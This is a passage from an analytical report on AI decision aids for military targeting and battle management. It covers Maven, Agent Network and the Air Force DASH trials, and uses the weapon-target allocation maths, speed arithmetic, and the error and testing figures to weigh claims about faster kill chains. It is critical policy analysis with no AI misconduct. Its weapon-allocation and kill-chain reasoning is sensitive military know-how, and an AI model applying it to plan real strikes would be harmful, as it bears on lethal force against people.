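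CSIS describes a ranking of weapons for a single strike, not a joint plan for all targets. If one analyst takes weapon A, the top choice for target 1, a second analyst who opens target 2 a minute later gets weapon B. Each analyst has followed a good recommendation, but the combined result is the 9.6 plan. Maven's planning functions may well prevent this, but the public demonstrations do not show it.

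The Army tested an earlier matching program, FIRESTORM, in 2020 at Project Convergence, an exercise in the Arizona desert. FIRESTORM took in target reports, compared them with the available weapons and recommended which weapon should fire. A person then approved or rejected the pairing.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, modelled its programme Adapting Cross-Domain Kill-Webs (ACK) on a market. A commander who needs something done, such as blinding a radar for ten minutes, acts as the buyer. Units in different services act as sellers and offer what they could supply. Software then combines the offers into complete options, each with a sensor, a shooter and whatever support they need. DARPA described ACK as a decision aid, so it too makes recommendations. The advantage of this design is that no central planner has to know every unit's condition. The weakness, as in any market, is that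 sellers decide how to describe what they offer, so a squadron that wants to keep its jets for its own mission can make its offer unattractive.

The newest tool is Agent Network, which the Department of War (the Defense Department's new name) announced on 25 June 2026. Agents are AI programs that carry out a series of steps without a person prompting each one. According to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the tool's agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. Palantir and Lumbra, a company led by former soldiers and intelligence officers, supply the tool. Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) reports that the aim is to embed the agents in systems such as Maven.

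According to the announcement, Agent Network does not select or strike targets autonomously. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* likewise describes agents that recommend courses of action under human supervision. But the article also lists "predictive targeting" among the first uses, and CDAO, the office in charge, says the project covers everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution". These descriptions are compatible if people make each decision along the way. Still, an agent that reduces thousands of reports to three options has done a good deal of selecting, because a commander can reject all three but cannot choose an option the agent left out. The Pentagon promises rigorous testing but has not published any results.

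| System | What the software does | Recommends or assigns |
|---|---|---|
| Maven | Ranks weapons for a chosen target | Recommends |
| FIRESTORM | Paired targets with weapons in a 2020 exercise | Recommended |
| ACK | Combines units' offers into options | Recommends |
| Agent Network | Scans data and drafts options | Recommends, according to the Pentagon |
| GIS Arta | Offers a target to crews within range | Recommends |
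| Aegis in its automatic mode | Chooses and launches interceptors under rules set beforehand | Assigns |
| Autenrieb and Ostermann's language model | Directs interceptors | Assigns, in simulation |
| Mammadov and colleagues' auction | Lets units agree on a plan | Assigns, in simulation |

Software that assigns weapons without human approval for each assignment is most developed in the defence of ships against missiles, where time is short, the targets are clearly weapons, and few civilians are nearby. None of these conditions holds for a truck on a public road. Systems that recommend weapons also differ less from systems that assign them than they appear to in the table, because a recommendation that staff always accept has the same effect as an assignment.

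### What the equation leaves out

The formula multiplies the target's chances of surviving each weapon, which assumes that the weapons fail independently. Under that assumption, two missiles that each hit 80% of the time have a 96% chance of destroying the target. But if missiles usually miss because the target's recorded position is wrong, both will tend to miss together. The true figure then stays near 80%, and a planner who relies on the 96% may move on before the target is destroyed.

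It also adds up the targets' values as if the value of each didn't depend on what happens to the others. Suppose an enemy division can cross a river by either of two bridges. Destroying only one achieves little, but destroying both stops the division. Scoring each bridge separately can't capture this. Planners can treat the two bridges as a single target, but only if someone has noticed the connection.

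A plan can have a good average result and still carry a risk that nobody would accept. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) therefore adds limits on the risk that a target gets through or that the defender loses the site. In the small example, requiring at least a 90% probability of destroying target 1, the most important target, would mean assigning both weapons to it. The expected total would then fall from 14.2 to 9.4.

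Later needs are harder to include. The basic formula gives an unused weapon no value, so it will assign the last interceptor to a cheap decoy if there is no better target. Suppose the decoy is worth 2 and the interceptor works 80% of the time. Firing gains 1.6 on average. If there is an even chance that a missile worth 8 will arrive tomorrow, keeping the interceptor gains 3.2 on average. Mammadov and colleagues include a cost for each weapon, and a cost of 3.2 would give the right answer here, but setting that number requires forecasting the enemy's plans and the next delivery of ammunition.

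Prices are a poor substitute for that forecast. Stanley (2026) told Congress in *Written Statement for the Record* that firing a missile worth millions of dollars at a $20,000 drone is "a losing equation". That reasoning makes sense for long-term purchasing, but the decision to fire should weigh the missile's price against the value of what the drone would hit. A $2 million interceptor is worth firing to save a $100 million radar, unless it is the last one and a worse threat is coming.

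Some legal rules are easy to express mathematically. If a bomb's blast would reach a hospital, a programmer can fix that pairing of weapon and target at zero so that the solver never selects it. The law of war also forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, but that judgement depends on the particular place and time, and "excessive" has no agreed number. Giving civilians a negative value in the formula would not solve this, because a sufficiently valuable target could then outweigh any amount of harm.

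The political effects depend on who sets the target values. A brigade under fire may rate destroying a bridge 9 out of 10, while a government that hopes to sign a ceasefire next week and send aid across that bridge may give its destruction a negative value. The solver will produce an optimal plan from either set of values, and a shared network makes it more likely that one headquarters' values will determine how another's weapons are used.

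## Whether faster decisions give an advantage

The Pentagon's main reason for buying software that ranks targets and weapons is to act sooner than the enemy can. The argument has three premises:

1. The side that completes the kill chain sooner strikes more and suffers less.
2. Analysis and coordination are the slow part of the chain.
3. AI shortens them without losing more in quality than it gains in time.

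If all three are true, JADC2 should help a force win. But a force might identify targets in seconds and still wait an hour for a jet to strike them, or destroy thousands of targets without achieving its government's war aims.

### From Boyd's loop to "decision advantage"

The first premise draws heavily on the work of John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot who became a theorist of war in the 1970s. Boyd wanted to explain why American F-86 pilots in the Korean War did so well against the MiG-15, which could climb faster and higher. He pointed to the F-86's better cockpit view and to controls that let its pilot switch manoeuvres sooner, so that the MiG pilot kept responding to a move the F-86 had already finished.

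Boyd generalised this into a four-step loop: observe, orient, decide and act. A side that goes round the loop faster changes the situation before its opponent has finished reacting to the last change. The Pentagon calls this "decision advantage", and GAO lists it among the department's top priorities. Feinberg used the phrase in his March 2026 memo on Maven to justify the programme's new status. That month Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI tools helped leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react" (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*).

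Boyd gave most weight to orienting, which is how people use their experience and expectations to interpret what they see. A staff that misreads the situation gains nothing by going through the loop faster. The published evidence for decision advantage is mostly about time and volume, which are much easier to measure than how well a staff understands the situation.

### Twenty people instead of two thousand

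In the best-known comparison, Probasco reported that the XVIII Airborne Corps, using Maven in its Scarlet Dragon exercises with about 20 staff, matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Probasco's team interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors, and watched one exercise in June 2023.

This is a reduction in staff, not a gain in speed. A smaller staff is still valuable, since 20 people are easier to move and hide than 2,000. But the exercises are hard to compare with the 2003 cell's work, because they ended with live fire at practice targets while the cell worked in a real war, and "performance" could mean the number of targets, the time per target or the share of good choices.

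The corps has also reported that the time it needed to pass a target digitally fell from 743 minutes to less than one, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. The corps put its rate at 55 targets a day and hoped to reach 5,000. Army leaders set a goal of 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to leave a target alone. If 20 people shared that work and each target needed only one of them, each person would have 72 seconds per target.

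NGA credits computer vision with a tenfold gain and language models with a fivefold gain. These correspond to a rise from under 100 targets a day to 1,000 and then 5,000. Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 Targets a Day*, which summarises an extract from Katrina Manson's book, describes these as targets that American forces hit, while GZERO Media (2026) describes them as targets that the system could process. The second reading is far more plausible, because the published totals for Iran never come close to 5,000 strikes a day.

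### The pace in Iran

The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, which began on 28 February 2026. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before Maven. The total passed 13,000 in the 39 days before the April ceasefire, according to CSIS's *Last Rounds?*. Adding two totals that officials gave along the way shows roughly how the pace changed:

| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
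|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | Over 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Next three days | About 1,000 | 330 |
| From then until 11 March | About 3,500 | 440 to 500 |
| From then until the ceasefire | About 7,500 | 280 |

Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) cites a slightly higher CSIS estimate of 300 to 500 a day after the first three weeks. By either figure, the campaign ran at less than a tenth of the rate the software could supposedly support.

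The first day is also a poor test of fast decisions. According to Klein (2026), in *CENTCOM Chief Admiral Brad Cooper*, Cooper later credited the campaign's results to "months of precise planning", so staff may have chosen many of the opening targets in advance. Manson (2026), in *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations*, reported that Cooper also called the assault nearly "double the scale" of the one that opened the Iraq war in 2003. If so, planners in 2003 managed an assault more than half as large without Maven, although they had far more staff. That is hard to reconcile with a tenfold gain, unless the baseline of under 100 targets a day comes from a much smaller operation. Manson has cautioned that AI need not explain the 1,000 targets, according to Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*.

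Central Command's spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, told Manson that AI screened incoming data first so that analysts could concentrate on verification. He would not name the tools. Newsmax reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war.

Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, gave one estimate from outside the Pentagon. He told CBS News, in *How the military is using AI in war*, that the military was processing about 1,000 potential targets a day and striking most of them, and that it could be ready for the next strike in under four hours. He said the analysis used to take days. Almost all the other figures come from people who use Maven, run it or sell it. Those figures measure output in targets, minutes and staff, but not how many of the targets were correctly identified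 or how much their loss hurt the enemy.

### How much faster analysis shortens a strike

Suppose a strike takes 60 minutes from detection to impact, with 40 minutes of analysis and coordination and 20 minutes of flight. If software makes the analysis and coordination ten times faster, they take 4 minutes and the whole strike takes 24, which is 2.5 times faster. Even if they were instant, the 20-minute flight would remain, so software could not make this strike more than three times faster.

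Computer engineers know this limit as Amdahl's law:

S = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ k)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the improved step, k is how many times faster that step becomes, and S is how many times faster the whole process becomes. If p = 2/3 and k = 10, S is 2.5.

The second premise is therefore much truer in some headquarters than in others. If the corps really needed 743 minutes to pass a target, a 20-minute flight added little to the delay. Cutting the 743 minutes to one would shorten the total from 763 minutes to 21, which is 36 times faster. After an improvement that large, the next one can save very little time. In the 24-minute chain, making the analysis another ten times faster would save less than 4 minutes, while keeping a jet close enough to arrive in 5 minutes would save 15.

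A modest gain can also decide whether a strike succeeds. If a launcher stays in the open for half an hour, the 24-minute chain is fast enough to hit it, but the 60-minute chain is not. The difference hardly matters for a bridge, because it does not move.

Planning offers more time to save than urgent strikes do. The US military's standard process for planning a day's air sorties takes 72 hours. In *Beyond Targeting*, published by the Georgetown University research centre CSET, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) argue that AI could make it much shorter. Air Force trials have begun to test whether the resulting plans would be any good. The study identifies access to data as the main obstacle, because much of what a planning tool needs exists only in individual units' slides and spreadsheets. This supports the premise that coordination is slow, but it also means that buying faster software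 may achieve little until somebody collects the data.

### Munitions, targets and damage

The number of strikes a force can carry out depends on more than the time each one takes, because staff can analyse one target while a jet flies to another. Twenty analysts who each spend 40 minutes on a target finish 30 targets an hour. If software cuts that to 4 minutes, they finish 300. But if the aircraft and ships can strike only 15 an hour, or 360 a day, which is close to the average in Iran, then even without the software the analysts finish targets twice as fast as the force can strike them.

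The supply of weapons was one limit. CSIS estimated that the United States may have used more than half its prewar stock of four of the seven munitions CSIS examined. These included Patriot interceptors and long-range ground-attack missiles. Rebuilding all seven stocks will take one to four years. CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* gives slightly lower estimates of about half for three types and a third for the rest.

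The shortage did not stop the bombing. Once Iran's air defences had collapsed, aircraft could fly closer and drop guided bombs that cost less than $100,000 instead of firing long-range missiles that cost $2.6 million and carry the same 1,000-pound payload. Against China, which has strong air defences, the United States would need the long-range missiles for much longer, and a faster kill chain would use them up sooner.

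The supply of worthwhile targets was another limit. In July, after two weeks of strikes around the Strait of Hormuz, Cooper advised stopping because the military had hit most of its designated targets there, according to Axios' *Top U.S. military commander in Middle East advised halting Hormuz bombing* (2026). The remaining option was to resume the main campaign and strike the last 20% of its targets. If the 13,000 targets already struck were the other 80%, about 3,250 remained. Striking them would take ten days at the campaign's average pace, while software that can process 5,000 targets a day could process them in less than a day.

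Software can always propose more targets, but sensible planners strike the most valuable ones first, so the ten-thousandth is usually worth much less than the tenth. A daily count hides this difference. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. Staff may then lower their standard for "high-value" to keep the list full.

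Damage assessment is the last step of the kill chain and one of the hardest to speed up. A satellite can show a hole in a hangar roof within the hour, but it may take weeks to learn whether any launchers were inside. American officials gave conflicting impressions of the damage even after the main campaign. In May Cooper told senators that reports of Iran keeping most of its missiles and mobile launchers were "not accurate", though he would not discuss the classified figures. According to Fox News, the Defense Intelligence Agency assessed that Iran still had thousands of missiles and drones. Both could be right if Iran started with many more. If a staff doesn't know what it has destroyed, a faster kill chain may only mean that it bombs an empty hangar sooner.

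### What speed does to quality

The third premise has the least public evidence. Hawkins described targeting as a rigorous process in which people make the decisions, but that description does not show how often the process goes wrong.

Faster targeting can produce more mistakes even when the error rate falls. Suppose a staff approves 50 targets a day and is wrong about 10% of them, which is five mistakes. With AI, it approves 500 a day and is wrong about 4%, which is 20 mistakes. The error rate has fallen by more than half, but the number of people bombed by mistake may have quadrupled. Whether the faster pace is worth the additional mistakes depends on how much the extra 450 strikes achieve.

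Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience, this harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. He said AI that just copies existing tasks can produce those errors faster. The reported use of outdated intelligence in the Minab strike fits his description. He thought the biggest risk was that nobody would check the results afterwards, and so nobody could tell whether the tools had made things better or worse. Manson told GZERO Media that the pace was quietly eroding people's ability to cross-check.

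Shabibi examined early American use of AI targeting in Somalia and found that civilian harm rose after the technology was introduced, with no evidence that AI had reduced it. The programs were early versions, and AI may not have caused the rise. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that faster analysis also spares civilians.

### Whether more strikes brought the intended result

The best evidence for the first premise is the fall in Iranian fire. Iran launched more than 2,000 drones and 500 ballistic missiles in the first four days. After a week, drone launches were down by 83% and missile launches by 90%, according to CSIS. Measured from the average rate of those first four days, missile launches fell from about 125 a day to about 12. Iran may have been saving some missiles for later, but the rapid destruction of launchers and headquarters very probably contributed to the decline.

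Cooper told senators that the campaign had met every military objective, destroying about 90% of Iran's defence industry and more than 90% of its roughly 8,000 naval mines. CBS News' *CENTCOM chief tells senators Iran's hold on Strait of Hormuz has weakened* reported that he acknowledged Iran could still threaten ships. Up to about 800 mines would remain, and a shipping company may keep its tankers away for fear of a handful.

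Ben Ari (2026) reported in *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* that Iran was still disrupting traffic through the Strait of Hormuz six months into the war and that the dispute over its nuclear programme remained unresolved. Fighting around the strait grew heavier again from mid-November, and Iran hit at least 15 merchant ships in two weeks, according to The Times of Israel's *US-Iran fighting around Hormuz heating up significantly*. On 4 December, Iran's top security official said the strait would stay closed until the United States met seven conditions. President Trump argues that an American naval blockade is choking Iran's economy and makes a deal unnecessary, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*.

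Feldstein's explanation is that leaders "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Cooper's defenders can reply that he met the military objectives he was given, and that reopening the strait by force would have taken more than targeting. These positions differ less than they seem to, because the first premise is only that the faster side strikes more and suffers less, not that it gets what it wants. The opening weeks mostly support that premise. But nobody can rerun the war with a slower kill chain, so it is impossible to say how much of the early success came from speed and how much from having more and better aircraft.

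Boyd's loop is also a poor fit for Iran's tactics in the strait, because going round the loop faster gives less advantage over an opponent who is content to wait. A mine does not have to react to anything, and a drone crew that attacks one tanker a day can choose its moment.

### Missile defence

Speed matters most in defence against missiles. A ballistic missile takes around eight minutes to fly 1,000 kilometres, so even the improved 24-minute chain would be too slow to stop it. The analyst Aaron McLean, speaking about Israel's defences, told CBS News that when hundreds of drones and missiles arrive over a few hours, no human team can decide in real time which to intercept and with what. He gave no measurements, but Iran's 2,500 launches in four days support his claim. They average one every 2.3 minutes, and the rate is higher during an attack because launches come in bursts.

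Most of the limits on offensive speed matter less in air and missile defense. The targets are whatever the enemy launches, and radar can often show quickly whether an interceptor has hit. Decisions also take up a large share of the available time because the interceptor's flight is short.

Faster decisions do not prevent interceptor shortages. American forces had fired more than 1,200 Patriots by late April, at over $4 million each, according to Ynet's *Trump holds off major Iran escalation after Pentagon warns of interceptor shortage*. That is about two years of production at the current rate of 600 a year, and roughly half of each year's output goes to allies. In July General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, warned that renewed large-scale fighting could dangerously reduce the stock, which helped persuade Trump to put off a bigger campaign. Days earlier, a ballistic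 missile had got through American defences in Jordan and killed three soldiers.

Faster decisions can save some of these interceptors by leaving time to check whether the first shot hit before firing a second. At the 70% success rate in the earlier example, a defender facing 100 missiles would use 70 fewer interceptors on average than if it fired two at each missile at once. At $4 million per interceptor, that would save $280 million.

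This strongly supports automation but only partly supports JADC2, because Aegis could choose and launch interceptors for a single ship decades ago. A joint network can also stop an Army battery and a Navy ship from both firing at the same missile, but there seems to be no public figure for how many interceptors this saved in the Gulf.

Haste can be deadly in defence as well as dangerous in a crisis between major powers. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, an Aegis cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. O'Connor notes that investigators blamed human error by an overwhelmed crew. Better software might have helped the crew identify the aircraft, but a faster launch would only have given them less time to notice their mistake.

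## Reliability: how often the machine's plans are right

The crew of the *Vincennes* acted quickly and misidentified the aircraft, and a headquarters that lets software draft plans in seconds runs a similar risk. That risk depends partly on the software's reliability, which is how often it performs correctly under the conditions its makers designed and tested it for. A planning tool can be fast but unreliable. The next section covers tools that are reliable but brittle, meaning that they fail sharply under other conditions.

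### What counts as a correct plan

Engineers can check a detector's answer against the object in the picture, which either is a launcher or isn't. Plans are harder to mark. Suppose a tool proposes to attack a missile boat in a cove with a jet that carries a heat-seeking missile. An evaluator could ask four different questions about the plan:

1. Is it feasible? The jet needs enough fuel to get there and back, and the missile has to be on the jet.
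2. Is it tactically valid? The missile's sensor must be able to see the boat through the day's cloud, and the jet needs a reasonable chance of surviving the boat's defences.
3. Is it lawful? The commander needs the authority to strike, and the expected harm to the fishing village nearby must not be excessive.
4. Is it the best plan available? A shore battery might do the same job without risking a pilot.

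Software can check a plan's feasibility fairly well using tables of fuel and distance. Judging tactical validity takes experts, and they disagree. Whether a strike is lawful may depend on facts that nobody has entered into the system, such as a festival in the village that day. Choosing the best plan requires first deciding how much the boat, the jet and the missile are worth. A plan can pass some of these tests and fail others, so a figure such as "97% correct" means little unless the testers say which tests they used.

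### Seven times faster, then four hundred

The most detailed public results come from a series of Air Force experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each experiment, software developers work for two weeks in Las Vegas with battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight. The series follows the Air Force's Transformational Model, which divides command and control into 52 decisions. Thirteen of these make up battle management, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*, and each DASH in 2025 tested one of them.

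DASH-1, in April 2025, covered deciding what to do with an object on the map, such as striking, rescuing or resupplying it. The actions had to be "possible, permissible, and desirable", criteria close to the four questions above. Battle managers from the United States and Canada worked through one scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with software that four companies and a military team had just written. Henley (2025), in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*, reported that average decision time fell to a seventh and that the software produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with human error".

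That is a good result for about a week of coding, but the Air Force gave no error rate for either side. The battle managers also used the software second, after practising on a similar scenario, so practice may explain some of the gain.

At DASH-2 in July, teams built the weapon-matching tools mentioned earlier. Major General Claude said that people produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that this is 400 times as many plans per minute. But Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the series, said that recommendations came only sixteen times faster in the same experiment. The two officers were presumably measuring different things.

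In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude's example of an unworkable plan was one in which the software proposed using a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. This error is harder for an officer to notice than a jet sent without fuel, because the officer has to know that the weapon's sensor can't see through cloud.

In the more favourable official account, the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software was about as accurate as people. Both accounts can be true if people also produced many unworkable plans. The only percentage comes from Ohlund, who said in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) that about 70% of one company's recommendations were valid, and that one correction to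 the algorithm would have raised that to more than 90%. Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, said the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message, which he took as a sign that the Air Force should organise its data better.

Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, 90 of every 300 would be invalid. The tools ranked their solutions, so a battle manager would read only the top few, but the published figures do not show whether the invalid ones ranked near the bottom.

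A tool that is wrong 30% of the time can still be useful if its users can recognise a bad plan. If an officer needs two minutes to check each plan and 70% of them are valid, the officer reads 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4, plans on average to find a good one. That takes about three minutes, compared with the 16 minutes people needed to write three plans. An officer who cannot tell good plans from bad gets a plan faster, but it still has a 30% chance of being wrong.

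### 97% against 48%

The most favorable result for these tools came from DASH-3 in September 2025, where the task was to build a full course of action, such as a bomber's route and the tankers, jammers and other support it needs along the way. Henley (2026) reported in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, and that AI systems could produce plans in under a minute. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard.

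Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, which draws on an interview with Ohlund, explains much of the gap. The organisers deliberately gave the participants unfamiliar problems that crossed several domains, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship, and put them under stress for an hour. Most had trained for air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The participants also had to use unclassified approximations of their normal weapons data, because getting new software approved for classified networks can take months.

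Neither the people nor the software had seen the problems before. Both received about 20 pages of guidance and tables, including each weapon's chance of defeating a given target. Under pressure, people forgot or misremembered some of it, while the best tools did not. But the company with the 97% score had first reworked every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its tool could use. The score therefore reflects both the tool and careful human preparation, which somebody would have to repeat in a real operation whenever the guidance changed.

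Weather played only a small part in DASH-3. The simulation could not fully include it, so organisers announced airfield closures and delays manually. Claude's example of a bad plan in DASH-2 was a weapon that didn't suit the weather, so DASH-3 may not have fully tested a known weakness.

The 97% is also the best score among six companies, and neither account gives the other five. The highest of six scores tends to overstate the winner's true rate, because luck helps decide who comes first. Both accounts also omit how many plans the evaluators marked. If 32 of 33 plans passed, the tool's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%, whereas 970 passes out of 1,000 would narrow the range to 96% to 98%.

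Even a valid plan may need work. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, told Henley that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. The organisers saw no hallucinations (outputs that a model makes up), but Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the six tools was ready for operational use.

DASH-3 is decent evidence that a well-prepared tool can produce better plans than stressed people working outside their specialty, but weak evidence about how it would compare with an experienced joint staff using its own data. In a headquarters, people would use the tool, but the published figures compare its plans with people's plans and don't give a score for plans people make with it.

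### The trials of 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force ran a trial called MASH, which linked the three decisions from the earlier experiments. Each simulation ran tools from three companies in sequence, and an orchestrator program from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed the data between them. Battle managers from the Air Force and, for the first time, the Space Force looked for faults in the software's reasoning, and developers sitting behind them fixed what they could.

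Captain Adam Sochia said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier, but with the tool the team finished five or six in the same time. Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, reported that the volume and quality of the plans rose sharply in the second week, but did not report what share were valid. The users had a week's practice by then, so better software may not explain all of the rise. In July, Ohlund told DefenseScoop (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026) that the data were still being analyzed. He mentioned early trends in speed and in the number of options, but not in accuracy.

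Another DASH followed in July, with a mixed crew under a Space Force officer. Its scenarios included changes to the rules of engagement during the exercise, which makes them more realistic than a fixed problem. Software measured each run in real time so that developers could compare the crew's work with and without their tools. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley quoted officials on faster decisions but again gave no accuracy figures.

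Ohlund now wants problems that have no perfect answer, so that crews must weigh trade-offs. That is sensible training for war, but it makes the tool harder to score, because if two experienced officers would choose different plans, the score depends on which officer grades it.

The Air Force has published less about accuracy as the trials have become more realistic. The 2025 tools were quick prototypes and AI models have improved a great deal since, so error rates are probably lower now. But the best public figure is still the one from September 2025.

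### Thirty bad plans and thirteen steps

At 97% validity, about 30 of every 1,000 plans are bad. The consequences of those failures matter more than their number, but a validity rate counts them all equally. A plan that gives a tanker the wrong meeting point may force a jet to turn back, while one that gives a bomb the wrong building can kill people.

A faster tool can produce more bad plans in total even if it fails less often. In 19 hours, a team working at the DASH-3 speed and error rate would write 60 plans, about 31 of them bad. A tool that takes a minute per plan and fails 3% of the time would write 1,140, about 34 of them bad. In practice a staff would carry out only a few of these plans, so the number of bad ones it carries out depends on how well it chooses.

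The DASH-3 score also covers only one of the 13 decisions in battle management, and each decision feeds the next. If each decision succeeded 97% of the time, independently of the others, all 13 would succeed 0.97¹³ = 67% of the time, and about one plan in three would contain a mistake. The same calculation for the three linked tools in MASH would give 0.97³ = 91%.

The assumption that the steps fail independently is probably wrong. If the data wrongly show an airfield as open, the tool that picks the aircraft and the tool that plans its route may both fail on the same plan. For a given failure rate, fewer plans contain a mistake when the steps fail on the same plans. If all 13 steps fail on the same 3% of plans, 97% of plans are sound. If no two steps ever fail on the same plan, 13 × 3% = 39% of plans contain a mistake and 61% are sound.

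Checks between steps can make the chain much more reliable. Suppose a check after each step catches 80% of the mistakes and the staff correct them. Each step then fails 0.6% of the time instead of 3%, and the 13-step chain succeeds 0.994¹³ = 92% of the time.

| Assumption, with each step right 97% of the time | Chance that all 13 steps are right |
|---|---|
| No two steps fail on the same plan | 61% |
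| Steps fail independently | 67% |
| Independent, and checks catch half of the mistakes | 82% |
| Independent, and checks catch 80% of the mistakes | 92% |
| All steps fail on the same plans | 97% |

A single check at the end that caught 80% of the bad plans would do about as well, at 93%. But the checker would have to find a mistake that might lie twelve steps back, so the catch rate would probably be lower. Some checks take little work. A programmer can write a rule that rejects infrared weapons under thick cloud, and it will apply to every later plan, but such rules catch only mistakes that somebody has thought of.

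The calculation is also too pessimistic because it assumes that every mistake ruins the plan. A later step may expose an earlier error, for instance when the route planner finds that the chosen jet cannot reach the target. Since the success rates of the other steps are unknown, the 67% is best read as an illustration of how small error rates add up, not as a forecast.

### The comparison with human staffs

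Supporters of these tools can reply that the same arithmetic applies to a human staff, which goes through the same 13 decisions. If people got each one right 90% of the time, they would get all 13 right 25% of the time. People also forget things, as they did in DASH-3, and mistype coordinates when copying them from one screen to another. On this view, a commander should ask whether the machine's plans are better than the ones the staff would have written without it.

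That is the right test, and DASH-3 is one of the few public attempts at it. Its caveats also partly favour the software, because tired junior officers do face problems outside their training in war. DefenseScoop quotes a sergeant at DASH-2, Jacob Mucheberger, who said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' weapons. Under JADC2, many people like him would need to make full use of those weapons. A tool that suggests a satellite where he would have sent a manned aircraft is useful even if some of its other suggestions are poor.

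The tool should be compared with the staff it would assist. A tool whose plans are right 97% of the time would greatly improve on a team that is right 48% of the time, but not on one that already reaches 97%. A convincing trial would give the same problems to experienced joint staffs with and without the tool, and have evaluators mark the plans without knowing where they came from. It would also record how serious each mistake was, since a staff might reasonably prefer ten plans that waste fuel to one that bombs a clinic.

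The average may also hide how often plans fail at several headquarters at once. Two human staffs working separately will often make different mistakes, but if every headquarters uses the same software, a gap in its rules for cloudy weather, for example, can spoil plans at all of them on the same day.

### Who tests the software

American weapons normally go through three kinds of test. The contractor tests its own product, developmental testers check whether it meets the specification, and operational testers give it to ordinary military users in realistic conditions. For major programmes, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) approves the operational test plans and reports independently to Congress and the defense secretary. Congress wrote the office's core duties into law in 1983. DOT&E judges whether a system is effective, meaning that units can complete their missions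 with it, and suitable, which covers breakdowns, safety and training. It also judges whether the system would survive attack, including cyberattack.

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) suggests why independent tests matter. It covers 173 systems under the office's oversight, from trucks to missiles. In the year to September 2025, the office had enough data to judge the effectiveness of 11 systems and found four (36%) effective, compared with 53% over the previous nine years. It rated the testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations. Common faults included using systems early without operational testing and testing versions that differed from the ones troops received. Eleven systems are too few to show a trend, and most of the systems the office oversees are not command software.

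The annual report has entries for several command systems, including the Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System and the Global Command and Control System, but none for Maven or for JADC2 as a whole. DOT&E also sent Congress two reports on the Joint Fires Network and one on testing whether AI systems survive attack. Its summary lists all three as complete but does not give their findings.

Software that changes every few weeks is hard to test with traditional methods. If a tool runs n trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below roughly 3 ÷ n, so they need about 100 flawless trials to show that a step fails less than 3% of the time. For a chain of 13 independent steps to succeed 97% of the time, each step can fail only about 0.2% of the time, which takes about 1,500 flawless trials per step to show. An update may invalidate some of that evidence,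 and the XVIII Airborne Corps revised Maven's software every 90 days.

DOT&E wants to build diagnostics into software and to use data from contractor tests and daily operations. GAO has recommended that Pentagon policy require early involvement of testers, repeated testing and continuing input from users. The Pentagon agreed fully with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly with five, and rejected one.

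The test office has had fewer people for this work since May 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth reorganised it and cut nearly 100 civilian posts, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes streamlined some processes, but the remaining staff took on more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. One of the Pentagon's fast-track routes for new equipment also falls outside the office's formal mandate. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported that by May 2026 the office had missed a deadline to tell Congress how the cuts had affected its testing.

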